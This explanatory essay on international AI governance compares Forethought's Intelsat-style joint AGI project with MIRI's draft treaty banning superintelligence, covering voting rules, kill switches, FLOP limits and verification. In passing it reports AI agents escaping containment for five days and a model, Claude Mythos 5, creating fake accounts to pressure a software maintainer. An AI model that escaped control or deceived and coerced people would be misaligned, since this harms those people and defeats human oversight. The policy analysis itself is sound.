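When governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network, Comsat, a private American company, held 61 per cent of the votes and managed the network. In its 2026 note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a joint project on the same pattern to build AGI and then superintelligence. A coalition of democracies would control the project, which would own the models, and companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would build them under contract.

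### Why the United States took partners

In the summer of 1960, AT&T, the telephone company that carried almost all international calls from the United States, told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The government expected AT&T to serve mainly rich countries, where most of the traffic was, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AT&T was also working on satellites that moved across the sky, and these needed much more expensive ground stations than satellites that stay above one spot. President Kennedy wanted to win over developing countries, and he wanted a quick success in space after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit in April 1961.

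Congress created Comsat in 1962 to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers and the public each got half of its shares. Six of the 15 directors represented each group, and the president appointed the other three. AT&T could therefore own part of the business, but it lost the chance to run its own worldwide network.

The United States negotiated with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The agreements were ready two years after Congress acted. Intelsat had eleven original members, according to COMSAT (1978), the company's own history.

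### Two agreements and one dominant shareholder

Intelsat was based on two agreements, both published in the UK Treaty Series under the title *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the main agreement, and each then either signed the second, the Special Agreement, or named a public or private operator to sign it. France signed for itself, Britain named its Postmaster General, and the United States named Comsat. The treaty left relations between a government and its operator to that country's own law.

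The signatories of the Special Agreement paid for and owned the satellites in proportion to their quotas. The expected cost was $200 million, so Comsat's 61 per cent came to $122 million. A committee of signatories made the decisions. Each seat required a quota of at least 1.5 per cent, but signatories with smaller quotas could combine them to share a seat.

Comsat was therefore both the largest owner and the manager that the owners had to supervise. The agreements contained some protection against this conflict of interest. Comsat needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. It had to give committee members the information they needed to do their job, and let technicians nominated by other signatories help assess designs. Contractors had to disclose the inventions they made for the project, and every signatory could use those inventions in the system without paying royalties.

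### A vote on a satellite contract

Suppose that in 1964 Comsat, the largest member with 61 votes, asks the committee to approve a $5 million contract for the first satellites. Ordinary matters need only a simple majority of the votes cast, so Comsat can win those alone as long as members with another 8.5 votes attend to make a quorum. But a contract of this size is one of fourteen important matters that need at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member holds, or 73.5 in total. If the committee has not approved the contract after 60 days, the margin falls to 8.5 votes and the total to 69.5.

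| Who joins Comsat | Their votes | Passes at once? | Passes after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 8.4 | No | No |
| **Canada, Australia and Japan** | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| **France and West Germany** | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| **Britain and France** | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The European members had 30.5 votes together. If they all opposed the contract, they could delay it for 60 days, but after that Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly enough votes to pass it with Comsat. The United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The other members could not pass anything that Comsat opposed, because they had only 39 votes in total.

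Countries outside the original list could take up to 17 per cent of the quotas, which reduced all other shares in proportion. Comsat's share could thus fall to a minimum of about 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61). The margins of 12.5 and 8.5 votes stayed the same. With the newcomers at their limit, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only about 7.1 votes, too few to help Comsat pass the contract. Comsat and the newcomers, with their 17 votes, could have passed it without any other founder.

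Forethought reports that in practice the committee took most decisions unanimously. Comsat may have compromised before votes because it needed special majorities, or its partners may have seen little point in opposing a member they could not outvote.

### From American control to a private company

The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary. It set a target of 1 January 1970 for a permanent agreement but stayed in force until the replacement was ready, so delay favoured the United States. Governments agreed on the new text in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

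The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) set new rules for voting on the board. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all the governors except three, whatever their votes. The United States therefore lost its veto. On a board of 20, an American governor with 40 per cent could stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but needed three allies to block a decision, because any 17 governors could pass it. Comsat kept its management contract for six more years, and then Intelsat's own director general took over.

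Smaller countries gained less. In 1969 Kuwait objected that if votes were based on investment, fewer than ten countries would hold more than two-thirds of the shares and govern Intelsat, according to *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). The 1971 agreement created an assembly in which every government had one vote, but on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations, and the board still ran the satellites.

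Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on global satellite communications into the 1980s. From 1984 the United States encouraged private competitors, the first of which began launching satellites in 1988, and fibre-optic cables later took much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Intelsat's own decision-makers concluded that an intergovernmental organisation reacted too slowly to the market, according to *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. All 144 member governments approved privatisation in November 2000, according to SpaceDaily's *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved* (2000).

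On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a new company in Bermuda, and the signatories received shares in it. Comsat got 21.8 per cent. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to make sure the company continued to serve every region, including poor countries that depended on it. ITSO now has 149 member states and oversees SES, the satellite operator that bought Intelsat in July 2025.

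### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought defines AGI more strictly than Christoph does, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares.

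The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. All countries in good standing would share another 10 per cent, and the project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to new members and large companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could not vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's goals, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. To reach two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need 14.7 of the other 48, and the other founders' 15 would be just enough. Comsat needed nearly the same proportion in 1964, 12.5 of the other 39 votes.

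The rule that companies cannot vote leaves a loophole. If companies bought all 23 per cent of the shares and the project counted only the votes that someone could cast, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The founders' separate vote would still restrain the United States, but Forethought's draft treaty omits that vote. Negotiators should restore it or count the companies' shares in the total.

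The existing AI companies would become contractors, investors or smaller competitors. The project would hire one or more of them and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. It would own the resulting models, though members could later vote to pass the rights to a company. A company without a contract could keep selling products and training smaller models. To train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, which is more than ten thousand times Christoph's threshold for AGI, it would need the project's permission and would have to accept checks that the model could not automate much of AI research. The project could change the 10^27 limit as training methods improved.

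Countries that stayed out but obeyed the same limit would be in good standing. They could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and collect a share of the profits. Together they would own 10 per cent of the project, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, India would own about 0.9 per cent of the project and Tuvalu about 0.03 per cent. The members would promise not to use AI against other countries' sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose all trade connected with AI.

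| | Intelsat in 1964 | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Member governments and the operators they named | Member countries, while outsiders risk losing trade |
| **Who decides** | A committee with votes by investment, Comsat holding 61 per cent | A board with votes by equity, the United States holding 52 per cent |
| **Who checks** | The committee, which could inspect signatories' accounts | The project, for training runs above the limit |
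| **What a violator faces** | Suspension if it did not pay for three months | Exclusion from AI trade |
| **Where companies sit** | One as owner, voter and manager, others as contractors | Contractors, and shareholders without votes |

### Keys and kill switches

The founders would need protection against the United States as well as against spies. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine.

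Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with fuller notes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to split up the key that decrypts the weights. A two-person version needs only a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person knows one point on the line. Together they can draw the line and find the secret. Neither can learn anything about it alone, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six of the nine founders, the project would use a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine, and give each founder one point on it.

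This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. If American officials seized a data centre while the model was running, the other founders would have to shut the data centre down before anyone copied the weights. The author also doubts that Washington would accept foreign kill switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy them if it thought the others had broken the agreement. That would slow a country that seized the rest but might not stop it.

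### Three alternatives and the author's doubts

The note compares a joint project with three alternatives. A project run by the US government alone would be less bureaucratic and might keep secrets better. But a joint project would make it harder for one country to use AI to set up a dictatorship, and its pooled resources could give it a longer lead, with more room to pause at dangerous moments. According to the note, regulated private companies would probably innovate more and concentrate power less, but also race each other and guard their models less well. A UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but it would be harder to set up, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could get stuck in the Security Council.

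The author tentatively ranks the joint project first among the feasible options. The main doubts are that a large bureaucracy might make poor decisions, that the project could concentrate power, and that such an arrangement would be unusual. The author expects many details to be wrong and admits that the founding group leaves out most of the world's people.

In the notes the author has become even more hesitant, writing that AI research by AI may speed up progress less than they once expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe. The incidents of mid-2026 make it less likely that incentives are enough, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents and failed to do so. But the incidents are not evidence that a company working for nine governments would have done better.

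### A shared laboratory or the only laboratory

A "CERN for AI" usually means a more modest project. At CERN, European countries jointly fund physics experiments that none of them could easily afford alone, the scientists publish their results, and other countries remain free to build their own accelerators. An AI laboratory like this could study how to control advanced models without taking over any company. It would do little to slow a race, because OpenAI or a Chinese developer could read its papers and keep building their own models. Forethought prefers Intelsat as a precedent because people will probably use AGI, like satellites, mainly for commerce rather than science.

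Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a more restrictive plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else. Narrow AI could continue to flourish. *Taking control* (2023) describes a similar consortium with an isolated network, security clearances for staff, and a global cap on the computing power that others could use. The consortium would recruit researchers from around the world to learn how to control powerful systems.

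Both plans depend on a monopoly but would use it differently. The consortium in *Taking control* would innovate only once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe, while the cap held rivals back. Forethought's project would outspend its rivals, then use its lead to slow down near the most dangerous stage. This could accelerate AI at first, which the author would gladly accept in exchange for more control later. That tradeoff would be a bad one if the project built the larger models but its members could not agree to stop.

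Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. Forethought prioritizes feasibility, so its proposal gives the United States a majority and the companies contracts.

### Would the partners be able to restrain the leader?

A coalition can be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country. If the United States built AGI alone, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. As *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out, a consortium could control the whole chip supply chain. It would also leave fewer countries outside strong enough to oppose it. Forethought answers that the members would restrain each other, because each would fear the others and insist on checks. It also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single leader to want authoritarian rule.

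Intelsat gives this answer some support. The United States had the technology and money to build a network alone, but it chose to share control. It later gave up its veto and its company's management role, as it had expected to when it signed the first agreement. However, all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to think their bargaining position would improve. A country that controlled AGI could instead use it to extend its lead, which would weaken the bargaining position of the others.

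The timing of the permanent agreement is therefore a serious weakness in Forethought's draft. The temporary rules could last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever is sooner. By then the United States might no longer need its partners' chips, money or consent. The smaller founders would be safer if they settled the permanent voting rules before the project trained its first large model, while the United States still depended on them.

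### What China could do about it

Beijing could see the project as an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. China could buy a minority share, or accept a limit on its developers in return for access and a small part of the profits. If it refused, it would face a trade ban. China might describe that choice as "digital hegemony", which Fu Cong complained about at the Security Council. A government that thought a rival was about to gain decisive power might also try to sabotage the project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict.

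Forethought's proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make membership more acceptable. There is a precedent in Intelsat, which Taiwan's government left in December 1976 and Beijing joined the following August, according to the United Nations Treaty Series. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the project would depend heavily on a place without a founder's vote.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and organised a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small. This is weak evidence that a Chinese rival to a joint AI project would also remain small. Soviet satellite technology was behind, and most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the Soviet Union had little reason to build an international network. China has a large AI industry only some months behind the frontier and strong reason to compete. An American promise to pause would also reassure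 China less if nine allies were using the pause to prepare a larger training run.

### Would committees slow down safety work?

Researchers could be left waiting for computers while nine governments argued over contracts. Members would probably also want jobs and data centres in return for their money. The 1964 agreement asked Comsat to spread contracts among members roughly in line with their quotas when bids were otherwise equal. An AI project might similarly have to split a safety team among several countries to satisfy their parliaments.

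Intelsat was nevertheless quick at first. It launched its first satellite eight months after governments signed the agreements and achieved global coverage in 1969. The small group of negotiators and the temporary agreement helped, but Comsat had ordered the satellite before the signing. The complaints about slow decisions came in the 1990s, when Intelsat had far more members and serious competitors.

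Speed matters more for some decisions than for others. A delay before releasing a dangerous model might be welcome, but a 60-day wait like Intelsat's would be too long if agents had escaped, as OpenAI's did for five days in July. A single founder could use the kill switches immediately if it did not need the others' permission. The board could approve a research budget once a year and let the contractor's scientists decide how to spend it. Intelsat's record cannot show whether safety research would go well under such an arrangement, because its engineers knew what a working satellite had to do, but nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

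### Why the companies might refuse

A leading AI company would give up ownership of its most valuable future product. It could lose the contract to a rival, and even as a shareholder it would have no vote. Forethought hopes that training runs several times larger than a company could afford would make the work attractive. This offer would appeal most to a company falling behind. The leader might prefer to raise the money itself, unless its government banned rival training runs. The Trump administration has so far refused even to require licences.

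The American government had much more power over satellite companies in the 1960s than it has over AI companies today. It controlled every American rocket, and from 1965 it prohibited launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. AT&T had plans and experimental satellites but no commercial satellite network to give up. Private companies own nearly all AI chips and already have paying customers, so to create a joint project, the government would have to take away working businesses or buy their owners' consent.

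A less drastic option would be to leave development to the companies, regulate them more strictly, and let foreign governments and investors own much more of them. That would spread the profits without creating a monopoly. But small shareholders in several competing companies could not stop the race between them, and a foreign government that owned 2 per cent of OpenAI would not hold a key to its models.

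Congress overcame AT&T's resistance partly by giving the carriers half of Comsat's shares and six of its 15 board seats. AI companies might ask for similar terms, such as guaranteed contracts or seats on the board. Those terms would make a joint project easier to start, but the companies would then help supervise their own work.

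## A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

A treaty of prohibition would bar everyone from building superintelligence until scientists knew how to do so safely, whereas a joint project would let one organisation build it. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in July 2026) sets out fifteen articles covering training limits, inspections and the response to violations. Companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train more capable general-purpose ones.

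### Which training runs the draft prohibits

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft sets limits much earlier, on the size of the training run. A run that exceeds them without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developer says it is for. In 1946, Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted to treat unauthorised uranium mines in much the same way.

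| Training run | Size in FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Up to 10^22 | No report or permission |
| **Medium** | 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| **Large** | Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| **Further training of a model older than the treaty** | Above 10^23 | Prohibited |

GPT-3 would fall in the medium range. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the ceiling, so the treaty would prohibit a run of that size. The ceiling is a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they describe many of the draft's numbers as guesses.

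Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data and estimate how many FLOP the run would use. It could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The body could also exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the ceiling.

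### How to estimate the size of a run

Inspectors can estimate training computation from four numbers:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

The third number is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a laboratory runs 16 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of their capacity. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

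16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

This run would pass the reporting limit after 18 days, so the laboratory would need approval before starting it. At the same rate, the run would take about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

The chips in the example are close to Nvidia's H100, which the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Scher and colleagues make less cautious assumptions: 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. On those assumptions, 16 chips reach the reporting limit in about a week and the ceiling in two years. This is partly why the draft requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

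On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the ceiling in under three hours and Forethought's limit of 10^27 in about four months. Annual inspections, which many nuclear plants receive, would therefore be useless. The draft requires continuous monitoring of large data centres and requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

### A council of two

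The United States and China would form an Executive Council and have to agree on every decision. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote unless the two admitted them to the council. Scher and colleagues justify this by the two countries' lead in AI. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the two countries paused.

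A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change a FLOP limit immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency took years to write its Additional Protocol. The council could also amend the treaty itself, and amendments would bind every member once the United States and China agreed, so a smaller state would in effect be consenting in advance to rules it had not seen.

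Each member would have 120 days to register its large clusters and, if necessary, move them into declared facilities. The paper's own timetable is less optimistic, with clusters of 10,000 chips expected to be registered on the first day, clusters of 100 by about day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. The early stages would still cover most of the world's AI chips, because most are in a few large data centres.

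Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could sell chips to each other but normally not to outsiders, which would give countries a trade incentive to join, as the ozone treaty does. Both council members would have to consent to sales of chipmaking machines. Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

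### Violations and withdrawal

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also order up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

The council needs consensus for all of this, so China could block a US request to inspect a suspicious site on its territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft is therefore weakest in the highest-stakes cases. It partly compensates by letting the United States and China run their own verification programmes, using their intelligence services and full access to the technical body's data. Negotiators could fix the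 problem more directly by copying the chemical treaty's voting rule.

If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. A member with credible evidence could act without the council's permission, but would have to limit the harm, publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action. This is close to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, but with agreed rules.

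Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters violations better than a vague one. An explicit threat would also make ratification harder, since each parliament would have to accept in advance that foreign forces might bomb a data centre in its country. Countries outside the treaty would not have consented to such strikes at all. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and few governments would readily agree that a training run is one.

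A member could leave after twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain open to Protective Actions afterwards. This closes the gap that North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear facilities intact. The paper admits that this would be hard to enforce. It mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that let each superpower disable the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft treaty. Without such guarantees, the United States or China could leave and keep its data centres.

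### What companies could still do

| Business | Could continue | Would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **AI developer** | Selling existing models, making modest changes to them, building specialised systems | Training large general-purpose models and researching better ways to train them |
| **Chip company** | Making current AI chips for members, under supervision | Designing faster or more efficient AI chips |
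| **Cloud provider** | Renting out chips in monitored data centres | Running chips whose use nobody can verify |

Owners would keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. If the US government took over private property, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. Some companies would have American and Chinese auditors on their premises. A confidentiality contract could not stop an employee from reporting a violation. The companies would have no seat on the council or in the technical body.

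The hardest change would be commercial, because OpenAI and Anthropic attract customers and investors partly by promising a better model every few months. Under the draft, they would instead compete on price, reliability and specialised products, possibly for decades. OpenAI's proposal would let the limits rise as safeguards improved. Scher and colleagues suggest a much stricter test for lifting their limits, which might include years of demonstrated success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work.

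### Checking that nobody is training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's AI work. It assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on deception. Its estimates of when verification methods could be ready assume serious investment, which had hardly begun at the time. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the most secure kinds of chip.

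| Method | What it can establish | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Registers of chips and owners** | Who has the chips and where they should be | Less than a year |
| **Inspection and counting** | Whether the declared chips are really there | Less than a year |
| **Location signals from chips** | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Two to four years |
| **Limits on connections between groups of chips** | That a group can run models but cannot usefully join a large training run | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
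| **Secure processors beside the chips** | What the chips are doing, without exposing company secrets | One to two years to develop, and another to install |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Almost any claim, including what researchers are working on | Less than a year |

Monitoring how people use chips is the hardest part. In one method, the operator logs every job and inspectors rerun a sample of them in a data centre that both governments trust. If the results match, the log was accurate for those jobs. The inspectors then add up the chip time they cannot account for and check whether it would have been enough for a prohibited run.

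At the speed in the earlier example, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, just enough for one such run. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of those hours, the remaining 72,000 would allow only about a tenth of a run. But a centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in the same period, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent to rule out a run. As at large plutonium plants, accounting alone would not be enough, so inspectors could also limit the connections between chips.

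No data centre that both governments trust exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart say building one would be difficult. They conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research. But they think many agreements would be verifiable soon if governments gave inspectors enough access, because a person who can walk through a building and count chips can often replace a sophisticated device. How soon an agreement could be verified therefore depends largely on whether governments are willing to admit foreign inspectors. A government that refused would have to wait several years for the technical alternatives.

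Satellites can find large data centres by their size and power supply but are unlikely to show whether the chips inside are for AI. Interviews and whistleblowers can provide some of the missing information, since a large project involves many people. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum, which the nuclear safeguards do not. Asylum would probably help most in countries where reporting a secret programme could lead to prison.

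### Who wants a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, launched a Statement on Superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute has since counted about 134,000 signatures.

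It is less clear what the signatories would accept in a treaty. According to The Daily Beast, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Signing is also easy, and the institute's previous letter, which asked for a six-month pause in 2023, had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder.

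ControlAI, which Miotti founded, has focused on legislators. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and called for binding limits, up to a ban. Miotti also co-wrote the 2023 plan for a single multinational AI developer, but now describes prohibition as the only solution. He argues that a treaty would be enforceable because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips and large data centres are visible from space, but he expects enforcement to become harder as training becomes cheaper. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

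By then, both Britain and the United States had bills to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the American bill on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require that department to seek international agreements on a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI wants an enforceable deal with China, but it did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

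The bill also bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer in the British test in July, so the bill, read strictly, could ban models that already exist. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by limiting the FLOP used in training runs, but a small model could stay under that limit and still have a dangerous ability.

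### Could governments ever agree?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far above what governments tolerate in other industries. But people disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, which suggests that most put the chance lower.

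MIRI's *Summary* replies that many policies lack support until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. The July break-in partly tests this claim. It led to a Security Council meeting, and the Paris Declaration and the White House accord followed within months, but none of them limited training. A more serious incident might have a greater effect, but a plan for a treaty can't depend on one.

The paper also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, track their own chips and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test inspections only after that. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second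 step. The two governments have not announced a joint programme to track chips or an exchange of reports, and a treaty would depend on both.

### Better algorithms and AI researchers

More efficient training would gradually undermine the treaty's ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today could be trained under the ceiling in about four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to a seventh, equal to about two years' progress at once.

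In response, the draft's most controversial article restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body could also lower the FLOP limits, but if it kept lowering them, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the authors consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The limits on computing power will therefore not work for long unless the research restrictions do too. The authors concede that the treaty could still fail if someone found a different way to build AI that needed few chips.

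They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and try to keep them narrow. Work on medical diagnosis, climate models or new materials would remain unrestricted, but on prohibited topics the ban would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would almost certainly be challenged in court.

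Enforcement is somewhat easier because few people are involved. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. They could also offer them other jobs, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. The technical body would be an obvious employer because it would need many of the same skills.

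Events since the draft appeared have weakened this part of the plan. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so their draft let companies keep running them. By December 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, and interviews with scientists would reveal less about work that AI agents had done. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that once models could speed up the creation of superintelligence, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That would require more intrusive inspection than their draft provides, and a treaty negotiated now would need it from the start.

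### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would delay whatever a better general-purpose model might contribute to medicine or science. The authors accept this delay and point out that existing models and specialised systems would remain available. This is a better answer in 2026 than it was in 2025, because existing models can do much more. But waiting for each new generation makes the treaty less effective as well as easier to accept, because a freeze would then give up less and leave more dangerous models in use.

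The draft treaty would give governments registers of chips, access to private data centres and reasons to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They think having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to prevent a danger that might not appear.

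Narrow legal powers and public reporting could reduce the risk of abuse inside a country, but would do little to limit the power of the council, where two governments would make rules for everyone else. Smaller countries could ask for the right to reject amendments, or for a council seat for countries that supply essential equipment, such as the Netherlands. The draft lets the existing members decide whether to expand the council.

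### Should resilience come first?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would instead make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI, according to a summary by their critic oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Resilience here means a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The two also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty about AI as an important goal in itself.

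One objection to a ban, as oliviahelens reports it, is that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) calls for resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

Resilience has a large practical advantage, because a country can secure its hospitals' software or improve its detection of new diseases without American or Chinese agreement. These measures need no inspectors, and they help whether the attacker is an escaped AI agent or an ordinary criminal. They are also useful if predictions of superintelligence prove wrong, whereas a halt would then have sacrificed a great deal for little benefit.

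Scher and colleagues reply that attack is sometimes much cheaper than defence, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have better AI before defenders have repaired their systems. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. Their argument is strongest for disasters that nobody could recover from. It is much weaker for the cyberattacks and fraud that AI already makes easier, which a ban on new training would do little to reduce because existing models would stay in use.

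A government that is unsure about superintelligence can put off choosing between the two approaches. Scher and colleagues recommend several steps it could take now, such as locating AI chips, funding research on verification and preparing for AI incidents. These steps would cost far less than a halt and would shorten the time needed to impose a ban if the evidence of danger became stronger. Preparing for incidents is also a form of resilience.
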